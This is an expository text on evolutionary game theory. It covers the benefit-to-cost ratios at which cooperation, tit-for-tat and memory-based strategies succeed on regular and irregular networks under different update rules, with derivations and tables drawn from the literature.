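The exact threshold is always above k when it is positive, which explains why b/c > k was not quite enough in some of the simulations. With four neighbours and b/c = 5, for example, cooperation needs a population of more than 32. Chen's theorem also covers imitation updating, for which the threshold with 50 individuals and 10 neighbours each is 20.6, well above the 12 given by k + 2.

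When everyone is linked to at least half of the population, no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough for selection to favour cooperation. A negative τ means that selection can favour spite, in which an individual bears a cost to harm others. With N = 50 and k = 30, spite succeeds if the harm to each neighbour is more than 144 times the cost of inflicting it. The complete graph, where k = 49, shows why spite can succeed. A lone spiteful individual bears the cost 49 times, while each of the others suffers the harm once. It does better than the others if the harm is more than 49 times the cost, and in a population this small, selection depends on doing better than the others.

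A threshold shows whether selection helps cooperators, but not by how much. With 50 individuals, four neighbours each, b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over rises from 2% to only 2.018%. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) compares two irregular populations of 50 and similarly concludes that the critical ratio alone is not enough to say which structure is better for cooperation.

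### Tracing strategies back to a common ancestor

The exact result depends on coalescent theory, a method from population genetics that traces ancestry backwards in time. Without selection, each person copied their strategy from a random neighbour, who had copied it from a random neighbour, so the path back is a random walk on the graph. The walks from two people eventually meet at a common ancestor, and the sooner they meet, the more likely the two people are to have the same strategy.

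Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, turned this into a formula for any graph. Let tₙ be the expected meeting time of two walks that start n random steps apart. Allen and colleagues showed that tₙ is also the expected total time, during an invasion, for which two people n steps apart have different strategies. If the invasion lasts T in all, they have the same strategy for T − tₙ. A cooperator competes with people two steps away, so the comparison is:

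| | Cooperator | Individual two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Pays c for | T | T − t₂ |
| Receives b for | T − t₁ | T − t₃ |

The cooperator always helps, while its rival helps only if it is also a cooperator. The rival receives help from its own neighbours, who are three steps from the original cooperator. The cooperator does better if b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂, so the threshold for b/c is t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

*Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) gives t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3 for a regular graph of N individuals with k neighbours each. For 50 individuals with 10 neighbours each, these times are 49, 48 and 52, so the threshold t₂/(t₃ − t₁) is 48/3, or 16. With 30 neighbours each, t₃ falls to 48⅔, below t₁, because a three-step walk on so dense a graph sometimes ends where it began, and an individual always has the same strategy as herself. The rival then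 gets slightly more help from cooperators than the cooperator does, and the threshold is 48 divided by −⅓, or −144.

The three times depend only on N and k. A ring lattice with many triangles therefore has the same τ values as a random regular graph with the same N and k, even though pair approximation assumes no triangles.

This does not carry over to every game. In the public goods game, where groups of neighbours pay into a common pool, Wang and colleagues point out that the exact threshold depends on how many triangles the graph has and that pair approximation does not capture this. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016) found in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* that simulations of such group games matched the approximation on random regular graphs but differed from it systematically on some other graphs.

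In a two-player game, strategy 1 is more likely than strategy 2 to take over from a single mutant when σa₁₁ + a₁₂ > a₂₁ + σa₂₂. Richter (2019), in *Fixation properties of multiple cooperator configurations on regular graphs*, gives σ = [(k + 1)N − 4k]/[(k − 1)N] for a regular graph of N players with k neighbours each. In a large population this is (k + 1)/(k − 1), so with four neighbours each, payoffs between players using the same strategy are weighted 5/3 as heavily as payoffs between players using different strategies. In a large well-mixed population σ is 1, and the inequality is the ordinary condition for risk dominance.

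### Where the cooperators start

Chen's theorem averages over random placements. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs*, worked out the threshold for each arrangement. The threshold τ is the same wherever a lone cooperator starts, but with several cooperators it depends on their arrangement. Placing a second cooperator next to the first lowers the threshold.

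One example is the Frucht graph, a network of 12 individuals with three neighbours each and no symmetry. A single cooperator there needs a benefit-to-cost ratio above 5. Richter's values of σ for the same graph imply that the best placement of five cooperators lowers the threshold to 3.6, while three cooperators scattered as far apart as possible need a ratio of 6. On another small graph, adding cooperators can do harm, since the threshold is 28 for any lone cooperator but infinite for one arrangement of several. These differences fade as the population grows, because every arrangement then has a threshold close to k. Under birth-death updating, no arrangement helps cooperators.

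### What the methods can handle

All these thresholds assume weak selection. Allen and colleagues tested their threshold on four kinds of irregular network with 100 individuals, and it was still highly accurate when helping reduced the helper's fitness by 2.5%. For selection of any strength, there is no efficient general method for determining which strategy succeeds unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

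Wang and colleagues' review divides the coalescent method into three steps: deriving the condition for success from the update rule, inserting the game's payoffs to see which meeting times the condition requires, and solving for those times on the network. In Allen and colleagues' equations for the last step, the meeting time of two walks at different places is one unit of time plus the average meeting time after one of them, picked at random, has taken a step. Each pair of individuals has its own equation, so the computation grows quickly with population size. According to the review, a laptop runs out of memory at around 1,000 individuals, and the largest population solved this way in the literature has about 5,000, whereas a laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000.

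On a regular graph, the formula for τ makes this computation unnecessary for the donation game, but more complicated models still need it. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026), in which the game itself can change over time, requires the meeting times of three walks as well as two. The critical ratio in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) also depends on meeting times found by solving a system of linear equations. Wang and colleagues conclude that mathematics complements simulation, because some simple-looking mechanisms still have no analytical solution.

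### Unequal ties and separate networks

In a regular graph, all neighbours count equally, but most people have a few close ties and many loose ones. Allen and colleagues considered a large population in which everyone has one tie of strength s and k ties of strength 1, where stronger ties mean both more interaction and more copying. The threshold is (s + k)²/(s² + k). It is 10 when all ten ties are equal, and falls to 3.6 when one of the ten is nine times as strong as each of the others. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* uses the term "effective degree" for the value that replaces the number of neighbours in such cases.

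People may also copy different individuals from those they deal with. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, gave everyone h partners in the game and g role models, with l people in both groups. Under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > hg/l

Strategies spread only between people and their role models, so cooperators cluster only along those links. A partner who is not also a role model is no more likely to cooperate with a cooperator's neighbour than with anyone else, but helping that partner has the same cost. On average, a cooperator has l/g more cooperating partners than a rival defector but bears the cost of helping all h of its partners. Selection therefore favours cooperation when b × l/g > hc, which is the rule above. If the two networks coincide, h, g and l all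 equal k, and the rule reduces to the familiar b/c > k.

If each person has six partners and eight role models, and four people are in both groups, selection favours cooperation only when the benefit-to-cost ratio is above 12. In simulations with 15 million runs for each set of values, the threshold was about 12.5 in a population of 500 and about 15 in a population of 100. Swapping the numbers of partners and role models makes no difference under death-birth updating, but under imitation, having fewer partners than role models favours cooperation more than the reverse. If nobody plays with the people they copy, selection does not favour cooperation, however large the benefit.

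## Tit-for-tat against defectors on a regular graph

Without reciprocity, cooperators on a large regular graph, where everyone has k neighbours, need a benefit-to-cost ratio above k under death-birth updating, and no ratio is high enough under birth-death updating. In a well-mixed population, tit-for-tat can succeed at a lower ratio if games last many rounds, but a few tit-for-tat players among defectors always do worse than the defectors. In *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak calculate the ratio that tit-for-tat needs when neighbours on a regular graph play repeated games.

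Each individual plays a separate repeated donation game with every neighbour, and fitness depends on the total payoff from all k games. After each round, each game continues with probability w. Tit-for-tat players remember each neighbour separately, so they can keep helping one while refusing another. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* notes that most research on direct reciprocity either considers one game at a time or treats simultaneous games as independent in this way.

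### Putting the repeated game on a graph

To apply the replicator equation on graphs, we put the four payoffs of the repeated game into the formulas for H, the correction for local competition. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector then counts as earning −c + H, and the defector as earning b − H. For tit-for-tat, H becomes:

| Update rule | H |
|---|---|
| Birth-death, pairwise comparison | [bw − c(2 − w)]/[(1 − w)(k − 2)] |
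| Death-birth | [b(k + w) − c(k + 2 − w)]/[(1 − w)(k + 1)(k − 2)] |
| Imitation | [b(k + 3w) − c(k + 6 − 3w)]/[(1 − w)(k + 3)(k − 2)] |

Take stability under death-birth updating. Tit-for-tat is stable if its players earn more from one another than a defector earns from them, after the correction:

(b − c)/(1 − w) > b − H

Multiplying by 1 − w and moving everything to the left gives

bw − c + (1 − w)H > 0

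Now insert H from the table and multiply by (k + 1)(k − 2), which equals k² − k − 2:

(k² − k − 2)(bw − c) + b(k + w) − c(k + 2 − w) > 0

Collecting the terms in b and the terms in c leaves

b[k + (k² − k − 1)w] > c(k² − w)

so the threshold is

b/c > (k² − w)/[k + (k² − k − 1)w]

With three neighbours and w = 0.5, this is 8.5/5.5, or 1.55.

The other thresholds follow in the same way. In a well-mixed population, a tit-for-tat player's lead among tit-for-tat players is G = (bw − c)/(1 − w), and a defector's lead among defectors is L = c. On a graph these become G + H and L − H, and each standard of success compares the two as before:

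| Standard | Birth-death | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionarily stable | (k − w)/[(k − 1)w] | (k² − w)/[k + (k² − k − 1)w] |
| Defector disadvantageous | [3k − (k + 1)w]/[(2k − 1)w] | [3k² − (k² − k + 1)w]/[3k + (2k² − 2k − 1)w] |
| Risk-dominant | (2 − w)/w | [2k − (k − 1)w]/[2 + (k − 1)w] |
| Advantageous | [3k − (2k − 1)w]/[(k + 1)w] | [3k² − (2k² − 2k − 1)w]/[3k + (k² − k + 1)w] |
| Dominant | [k − (k − 1)w]/w | [k² − (k² − k − 1)w]/(k + w) |

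The formulas reduce to simpler models in two limits. If w is 0, each game lasts one round, so tit-for-tat players are unconditional helpers. All five death-birth thresholds are then k, and all five birth-death thresholds are infinite. As k grows, every threshold approaches its value in a well-mixed population.

### Three neighbours, two rounds

Suppose that everyone has three neighbours and that w is 0.5, so that games last two rounds on average. The thresholds for b/c are:

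| Standard | Well-mixed | Birth-death | Imitation | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionarily stable | 2 | 2.5 | 1.80 | 1.55 |
| Defector disadvantageous | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.92 | 1.62 |
| Risk-dominant | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Advantageous | 4 | 3.25 | 2.09 | 1.72 |
| Dominant | none | 4 | 2.33 | 1.86 |

Under death-birth and imitation updating, the graph lowers every threshold. Under birth-death updating, it raises the first two, leaves the third unchanged and lowers the last two, so defectors can invade a population of reciprocators more easily than in a well-mixed population. But a single reciprocator is also more likely to take over a population of defectors.

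The graph also brings the standards closer together. The ratio tit-for-tat needs to be advantageous is twice the ratio it needs to be stable in the well-mixed population, but only 11% higher under death-birth updating.

Reciprocity and graph structure reinforce each other under death-birth updating. Even the strictest threshold, the one for dominance, is below k whenever w is above zero, so tit-for-tat needs a lower benefit-to-cost ratio than unconditional helpers do on the same graph. It also needs a lower ratio than tit-for-tat does in a well-mixed population.

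### Why birth-death updating helps the risk-dominant strategy

Under birth-death updating, a tit-for-tat player competes with a neighbouring defector, and each has, on average, one tit-for-tat neighbour, one defecting neighbour, and k − 2 neighbours who are random members of the population.

The pair of neighbours with one of each strategy gives the risk-dominant strategy an advantage, whatever the composition of the population. The other k − 2 neighbours are random and act like a well-mixed population. The pair makes up two of the three neighbours when k = 3, but only two of the hundred when k = 100.

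The same reasoning gives all the birth-death thresholds without using H. If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, then so does a share [1 + (k − 2)x]/k of the neighbours of players on the border between the two strategies. With three neighbours, this local share rises from one third when tit-for-tat is very rare to two thirds when defectors are very rare. Tit-for-tat spreads if the local share is above the well-mixed break-even share x*. At b/c = 3.5 and w = 0.5, for example, x* is 40%, which the local share reaches when tit-for-tat makes up 20% of the population. At b/c = 2.6 and the same w, x* is 62.5%, and tit-for-tat has to make up 87.5% of the population to reach it.

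Birth-death updating multiplies the distance between the break-even share and one half by k/(k − 2), which is 3 for three neighbours and 1.25 for ten. If b/c equals (2 − w)/w, the break-even share is one half, so H is zero and the graph has no effect. The graph favours tit-for-tat above this ratio and defectors below it.

Ohtsuki and Nowak found the same pattern in other coordination games. Birth-death updating enlarges the range of starting points from which the risk-dominant strategy wins, even if everyone would do better with the other strategy. Death-birth and imitation updating can favour the strategy that is better for everyone.

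### How a few reciprocators can invade

When tit-for-tat players are very rare, they almost never meet in a well-mixed population. They still meet on a graph, where a typical tit-for-tat player on the border has one neighbour who also plays tit-for-tat and k − 1 who defect.

Under birth-death updating, a tit-for-tat player with one tit-for-tat neighbour earns (b − c)/(1 − w) from that neighbour and loses (k − 1)c to her defecting neighbours. The defector beside her also has one tit-for-tat neighbour and earns b. With k = 3, w = 0.5, b = 5 and c = 1, the tit-for-tat player earns 8 − 2 = 6 and the defector earns 5. If b falls to 4, both earn 4, so the threshold for dominance is b = 4.

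Rearranging the formula shows what dominance requires. If m is the average number of rounds after the first, w/(1 − w), the birth-death threshold for dominance is

b/c > 1 + k/m

A rare reciprocator loses to all her defecting neighbours and has to recover those losses in her long game with a single reciprocator. She loses more in the first round if she has more neighbours, but additional rounds give her more time to make up for it. When tit-for-tat is dominant, selection favours reciprocators at any share of the population, even when there are only a few. Nakamaru and colleagues had already found in lattice models that tit-for-tat can invade a population of defectors.

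### Death-birth updating and more distant rivals

Under death-birth updating, the competitors for an empty place are usually not neighbours of each other. Besides the dead individual, each competitor has on average one neighbour with its own strategy and k − 2 neighbours with random strategies. A tit-for-tat player earns (b − c)/(1 − w) from the neighbour that shares its strategy, while a defector earns nothing from the neighbour that shares its own.

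Ohtsuki and Nowak (2008), in *Evolutionary stability on graphs*, illustrate this with a line of invading defectors that runs through a population of residents. The defector at the tip of the line has one defector behind him and residents on all other sides. The invasion succeeds if the line is more likely to grow than to shrink. Let the residents play tit-for-tat, with three neighbours, w = 0.5, b = 2.2 and c = 1. The players who compete then have these payoffs:

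| Competition | Tit-for-tat player | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-death: the two players at the tip | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Death-birth, after the tit-for-tat player beside the tip dies | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| Death-birth, after the defector at the tip dies | 3.8 | 2.2 |

Under birth-death updating, the defector at the tip of the line competes with the tit-for-tat resident it has just exploited. That resident would earn 7.2 with three reciprocating neighbours, but if a defector replaces one of them, the resident loses a game worth 2.4 and helps the defector once without return. Under death-birth updating, the tip defector competes with residents farther away that never played with it. If the tip defector dies, the defector behind it in the line competes for its place, with only one tit-for-tat neighbour to exploit.

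At the same ratio of 2.2, tit-for-tat is stable in a well-mixed population, where residents earn 2.4 per game and a rare defector earns 2.2. This comparison ignores how defectors affect the payoffs of the residents they meet, because each resident in a large well-mixed population hardly ever meets one. On a graph, an invader can gain just by lowering the payoffs of the neighbours it competes with. A strategy can therefore be stable in a well-mixed population but unstable on a graph, or the reverse.

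### One threshold on a ring

The formulas for H do not work for k = 2, but *Evolutionary games on cycles* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) solves the ring exactly. The descendants of a single mutant form one unbroken block, which can grow or shrink only at its two ends. Unless the block or the rest of the ring is very short, the players near an end have neighbours of the same types whatever the block's length. Selection therefore favours the same strategy throughout the invasion.

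If we put the tit-for-tat payoffs into their conditions for a large ring under weak selection, a single mutant is advantageous, and a single defector disadvantageous, when b/c exceeds

- (2 − w)/w under birth-death updating,
- (8 − 3w)/(2 + 3w) under imitation,
- (4 − w)/(2 + w) under death-birth updating.

For w = 0.5, these thresholds are 3, 1.86 and 1.4. Setting k = 2 (a ring) in the general table gives the same birth-death and death-birth values for all five standards. The values differ more between standards as people have more neighbours.

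On the ring, the update rule also matters a lot when games are short. If w is 0.1, tit-for-tat needs a ratio of 19 under birth-death updating but only 1.86 under death-birth updating.

### Long games and many neighbours

Ohtsuki and Nowak calculated thresholds for three, ten and a hundred neighbours. In this table, BD stands for birth-death updating and DB for death-birth updating:

| Standard | w | k = 3, BD | k = 3, DB | k = 10, BD | k = 10, DB | k = 100, BD | k = 100, DB | Well-mixed |
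|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.1 | 14.5 | 2.54 | 11 | 5.29 | 10.09 | 9.18 | 10 |
| Stable | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.55 | 2.11 | 1.83 | 2.01 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Stable | 0.9 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Advantageous | 0.1 | 21.25 | 2.67 | 25.55 | 7.21 | 27.73 | 21.72 | 28 |
| Advantageous | 0.5 | 3.25 | 1.72 | 3.73 | 2.79 | 3.97 | 3.83 | 4 |
| Advantageous | 0.9 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
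| Dominant | 0.1 | 28 | 2.74 | 91 | 9.02 | 901 | 90.01 | none |
| Dominant | 0.5 | 4 | 1.86 | 11 | 5.29 | 101 | 50.25 | none |
| Dominant | 0.9 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 2.11 | 1.83 | 12.11 | 10.81 | none |

When games are short, cooperation depends mostly on the graph. With w = 0.1, most games end after one round, and tit-for-tat players with three neighbours need a benefit-to-cost ratio between 2.54 and 2.74 under death-birth updating, slightly below the 3 that unconditional helpers need. Under birth-death updating, the graph does not help unconditional helpers, so the thresholds for tit-for-tat are high.

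When games are long, k hardly affects stability or the chance of taking over. With w = 0.9, every threshold for these two standards lies between 1.08 and 1.33. A tit-for-tat player loses c to each defector once, however long their game lasts, but her gain from each reciprocator grows with the number of rounds. If games are long enough, the gain outweighs the losses for almost any mixture of neighbours, so the graph's effect on the mixture matters little.

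Dominance is the exception. It depends on the number of neighbours, k, because a rare reciprocator may have only one partner who helps her back. With 100 neighbours and ten-round games, the benefit-to-cost ratio must exceed 12.11 for tit-for-tat to dominate under birth-death updating. The effect of k disappears only when games last much longer than k rounds.

Ohtsuki and Nowak conclude that under death-birth and imitation updating, either few neighbours or long games are enough for reciprocators to succeed at a reasonably low ratio. Their comparison keeps w fixed while k changes, but in practice people with more neighbours may have less time for each. Suppose everyone has time for about 30 rounds. With three neighbours, each game lasts ten rounds, and tit-for-tat is advantageous above a ratio of 1.25 under birth-death updating and 1.12 under death-birth updating. With ten neighbours, each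 game lasts three rounds, and the thresholds rise to 2.36 and 1.99. If w stayed at 0.9, they would rise only to 1.30 and 1.24.

### How exact the thresholds are

The threshold for risk dominance has the firmest support. It depends on σ, the relative weight of payoffs between players of the same strategy. For tit-for-tat, the exact condition under weak selection is

b/c > [σ + (1 − w)]/[σ − (1 − w)]

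Under birth-death updating, *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* gives σ = (N − 2)/N, the same as in a well-mixed population of N individuals, so the graph does not change the threshold in a finite population either. With w = 0.5, the threshold is 3.5 for 20 individuals and 3.08 for 100, compared with 3 in the limit of large N. Under death-birth updating with three neighbours, the exact σ from the previous section gives 1.83 for 20 individuals and 1.69 for 100, compared with 1.67 in the same limit. Triangles in the graph do not affect this threshold, because σ depends only on N and k.

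The other thresholds may depend on triangles. Wang and colleagues point out that if payoffs are linear in the players' strategies, as in the one-shot donation game, a strategy's exact chance of taking over can be calculated from the meeting times of two random walks alone. The repeated game is not linear, because mutual help continues only if both partners reciprocate, so the exact calculation involves three walks, whose meeting times can depend on more than the number of neighbours.

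Ohtsuki and Nowak tested their stability conditions in simulations of simpler games. They started with 10,000 individuals using the same strategy, switched 100 at random to another strategy and counted the invaders after five generations, averaging over 10,000 runs. The conditions predicted the outcome well on random regular graphs with three to six neighbours and on a lattice with three. They worked fairly well on a square lattice, whose shortest loops have four links, but poorly on a lattice with six neighbours and many triangles. The thresholds for tit-for-tat are therefore only a rough guide among people whose friends are also friends with one another.

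*The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games* (Chen, 2020) also gives a partial proof. It shows that under death-birth updating, the shares of the strategies in a growing population follow a replicator equation with altered payoffs. The proof covers many graphs, including random regular ones, if selection is weak but still much stronger than 1/N. For the one-shot donation game on random regular graphs, it confirms the rule b/c > k. For general payoffs, which include those of tit-for-tat, the equation has the expected form, but Chen did not work out its constants explicitly. The theorem is not useful on large square lattices, because its conditions require selection so weak that the shares stay constant.

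These results all concern two strategies. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds thresholds for larger sets of strategies on networks.

### Mistakes that increase with the number of partners

Keeping track of a hundred partners is harder than keeping track of three. Ohtsuki and Nowak therefore considered a version in which tit-for-tat players choose the wrong move with probability

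s = k/[2(k + κ)]

The error rate rises with k towards one half, which is the rate for a player who chooses at random. The constant κ is the number of partners at which the error rate reaches one quarter. If κ is 5, players choose the wrong move 19% of the time with three partners, 33% with ten and 48% with a hundred.

The games go on indefinitely, so in the absence of mistakes any ratio above 1 would be enough, whatever the number of neighbours. With mistakes, the average payoffs per round are:

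| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | (b − c)/2 | −cs |
| **Always defect** | bs | 0 |

The halved payoff between tit-for-tat players does little damage by itself, because defectors get almost nothing if mistakes are rare. The damage increases with s because tit-for-tat players keep helping defectors by mistake, while defectors make no mistakes in this model.

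Applying the same correction H to these payoffs gives the ratios at which a single tit-for-tat player is advantageous:

- 1 + 3k²/[κ(k + 1)] under birth-death updating,
- 1 + 3k²(k − 1)/[3k² + κ(k + 1)²] under death-birth updating,
- 1 + 3k/κ in a well-mixed population with the same error rate.

The two graph formulas reproduce the values that Ohtsuki and Nowak report:

| κ | k | Error rate | Birth-death | Death-birth | Well-mixed, same error rate |
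|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 19% | 2.35 | 1.50 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 33% | 6.45 | 3.98 | 7 |
| 5 | 100 | 48% | 60.41 | 37.66 | 61 |
| 10 | 3 | 12% | 1.68 | 1.29 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 25% | 3.73 | 2.79 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 45% | 30.70 | 23.50 | 31 |
| 50 | 3 | 3% | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 10 | 8% | 1.55 | 1.43 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 100 | 33% | 6.94 | 6.50 | 7 |

The last column separates the effect of mistakes from the effect of the graph. Under birth-death updating, nearly all of the increase from 2.35 to 60.41 comes from mistakes, since a well-mixed population with the same error rates shows a similar increase, from 2.8 to 61. Death-birth updating limits the effect of mistakes, because even players who acted at random would help everyone half the time, and such helpers succeed when b/c exceeds k.

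Ohtsuki and Nowak infer that with realistic error rates, direct reciprocity works only when everyone in the network deals with a few others. The number depends on κ, which they chose for illustration rather than estimated from behaviour. If κ is 50, ten partners are manageable. Using tit-for-tat also makes mistakes look especially harmful, because its players never forgive one.

### Mix-ups between partners

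*Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) also found that one kind of mistake, crosstalk, does more harm when people have more neighbours. Crosstalk means that what happens in one game affects how a player acts in another. For example, if Charlie has just refused to help Bob, Bob may refuse to help Alice, although she helped him the last time they met. In the model, a player responds to the current partner as if they were the previous one with probability γ, the crosstalk rate.

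Ohtsuki and Nowak assumed that the crosstalk rate rises with k, but Reiter and colleagues did not. More neighbours make crosstalk more harmful because a mix-up has no effect if the previous and current partners are the same player. That happens half the time on a ring, but only one time in fifteen on a complete graph of 16 players.

To measure the difference, they placed one unconditional defector among 15 players of generous tit-for-tat, who forgave a defection one time in three, with b = 3 and c = 1. On a ring, the generous players earned more on average than the defector at crosstalk rates up to 0.85. On the complete graph, the limit was 0.41. The limits for a square lattice and a graph where each player had six neighbours were between these two values.

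Players had to be forgiving for cooperation to survive crosstalk. With ordinary tit-for-tat, any amount of crosstalk eventually allowed a single defector to end all cooperation, whatever the graph. On a lattice of 25 players with a crosstalk rate of 0.5, defection spread from the one defector to all 24 tit-for-tat players. When those 24 played generous tit-for-tat instead, only the players near the defector had lower payoffs.

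Too much forgiveness also fails, because the defector then receives more help. The more neighbours players have, the less generous they can be while still earning at least as much as the defector.

Reiter and colleagues also let strategies evolve among 16 players by imitation and occasional experimentation, with b = 10, c = 1 and intermediate selection strength. At a crosstalk rate of 0.5, generous reciprocity evolved on the ring and the square lattice. On the complete graph, cooperative strategies did not evolve, even though the benefit was ten times the cost.

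## A general threshold for repeated-game strategies on networks

Tit-for-tat and unconditional defection are two of the many ways to play a repeated game. A player might forgive one refusal but not two, or take her own last move into account as well as her partner's. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), Sun, Su and Wang let families of such strategies compete on any network. They found that they could calculate the threshold for cooperation from just two numbers, one for the family of strategies and one for the network.

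### The model

Neighbours play a repeated donation game that continues after each round with probability w. A reactive-n strategy responds to the partner's last n moves, and a memory-n strategy to the last n moves of both players. Tit-for-tat is reactive-1. Win-stay, lose-shift is memory-1, because a player has to know her own last move to repeat or change it. A deterministic strategy prescribes a definite move after every history, while a stochastic one prescribes a probability of helping. Players may also make the opposite of their intended move, with probability ε.

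The four deterministic reactive-1 rules are always help, always refuse, tit-for-tat, and anti-tit-for-tat, which does the opposite of the partner's last move. There are 16 memory-1 rules and 65,536 memory-2 rules. Each rule also needs a first move, so there are eight reactive-1 strategies and 32 memory-1 strategies.

Fitness depends on a player's average payoff from her neighbours. On a regular graph, averaging the payoffs instead of adding them divides them all by k, which does not change the weak-selection thresholds. Strategies spread by death-birth updating, interpreted as imitation. Occasionally a player explores by trying a strategy drawn at random from the family. Exploration is so rare that each new strategy takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so everybody plays the same strategy nearly all the time.

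Sun and colleagues count cooperation as successful if players help in more than half of all moves in the long run. Chance alone would produce exactly half, because each family of strategies includes, for every strategy, the one with helping and refusing swapped.

### One number for the strategies, one for the network

Under weak selection, cooperation succeeds when b/c exceeds

(Lτ + 1)/(τ + L)

The network coefficient τ is the threshold for unconditional helpers in the one-shot game, and it is close to k on a large regular graph. L depends on the family of strategies, the continuation probability and the error rate, but not on the network. For endless games without errors, L is 5 for deterministic reactive-1 strategies and 529/239 (about 2.21) for deterministic memory-1 strategies.

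In a well-mixed population of N individuals, τ is −(N − 1). When N is large, the 1 in the numerator and the L in the denominator hardly matter, so a family's L is about the benefit-to-cost ratio it needs in such a population. If L and τ are both above 1, the threshold on the network is lower than both.

### The special case of tit-for-tat

The earlier thresholds for tit-for-tat fit the same formula. The link is the structure coefficient σ, which Tarnita and colleagues introduced in *Strategy selection in structured populations* (2009). They showed that under weak selection, strategy 1 is more common than strategy 2 in the long run if

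σa₁₁ + a₁₂ > a₂₁ + σa₂₂

The coefficient σ depends on the population structure, the update rule and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. McAvoy and Wakeley (2020) point out in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* that the theorem established that σ exists but gave no general way to calculate it. Allen and colleagues later expressed σ in terms of the meeting times of random walks for death-birth updating with rare mutation.

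In the one-shot donation game, the condition becomes σ(b − c) − c > b, or b/c > (σ + 1)/(σ − 1). The right-hand side must be τ, so

σ = (τ + 1)/(τ − 1)

Now let tit-for-tat compete with unconditional defection. The condition is

σ(b − c)/(1 − w) − c > b

Multiplying by 1 − w and collecting terms gives the exact condition from the previous section:

b/c > [σ + (1 − w)]/[σ − (1 − w)]

Replacing σ by (τ + 1)/(τ − 1) turns this into

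b/c > [(2 − w)τ + w]/[wτ + (2 − w)]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by w gives (Lτ + 1)/(τ + L), where L = (2 − w)/w is the risk-dominance threshold for tit-for-tat in a large well-mixed population. Setting τ = k gives [2k − (k − 1)w]/[2 + (k − 1)w], the death-birth threshold for risk dominance that Ohtsuki and Nowak found in 2007. The 2025 formula therefore extends risk dominance, one of their five standards, to more strategies and to irregular networks. It does not replace the thresholds for stability or for a single mutant's success.

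### Where L comes from

*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* explains that when there are more than two strategies and mutation is rare, selection favours a strategy if its average advantage over the others in pairwise contests is positive. Only pairwise contests matter because the population almost never contains three strategies at once.

Let sᵢ be the share of moves in which two players of strategy i help each other. Let gᵢⱼ be the share of moves in which i helps j, minus the share in which j helps i. Strategy i then has the advantage over j if

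σ(b − c)(sᵢ − sⱼ) > (b + c)gᵢⱼ

The left side rewards a strategy for cooperating with its own kind, and the right side penalizes it for giving more than it gets. To find the effect on cooperation in the whole population, we weight each strategy's average advantage by sᵢ, since the spread of a strategy raises cooperation only to the extent that its players help one another. This gives

σ(b − c)V > (b + c)W

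Here V is the variance of sᵢ across the family. W is the average of sᵢ times the strategy's net giving, which is gᵢⱼ averaged over all opponents in the family. In a large well-mixed population, σ is 1 and the condition reduces to b/c > (V + W)/(V − W), so L = (V + W)/(V − W).

For the eight reactive-1 strategies in endless games without errors, the values are:

| Rule | First move | Helps its own kind | Net giving |
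|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | either | 1 | 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat | help | 1 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-tit-for-tat | help | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Anti-tit-for-tat | refuse | 1/2 | −1/8 |
| Always refuse | either | 0 | −1/2 |

V is 3/16 and W is 1/8, so L is 5. The unconditional helpers keep L high. They cooperate fully with one another, but they also help those who give nothing back.

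Memory-1 strategies have the same V, but their W is only about 0.07. Three of the eight reactive-1 strategies end up cooperating fully with their own kind, and two of those three help unconditionally. Twelve of the 32 memory-1 strategies also end up cooperating fully with their own kind, but only two of them help unconditionally, while the other ten can stop helping.

The condition can also be written as

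(b − c)/(b + c) > (W/V) × (1/σ)

The left side rises from 0 when b equals c towards 1 as b grows. The right side is the product of W/V, which depends on the strategies, and 1/σ, which depends on the network. In a large population where everyone has four neighbours, 1/σ is 0.6. For reactive-1 strategies W/V is 2/3, so the left side has to exceed 0.4, which means b/c must exceed about 2.33. For unconditional helpers in the one-shot game W/V is 1, so reciprocity does not lower their threshold and b/c must exceed 4.

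### Sparse and dense graphs

Endless, error-free games have the following thresholds:

| Population | τ | One-shot game | Reactive-1 | Memory-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large graph, k = 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.33 | 1.59 |
| N = 50, k = 10 | 16 | 16 | 3.86 | 2.00 |
| N = 50, k = 30 | −144 | none | 5.17 | 2.24 |
| N = 50, complete graph | −49 | none | 5.55 | 2.30 |
| Large well-mixed population | infinite | none | 5 | 2.21 |

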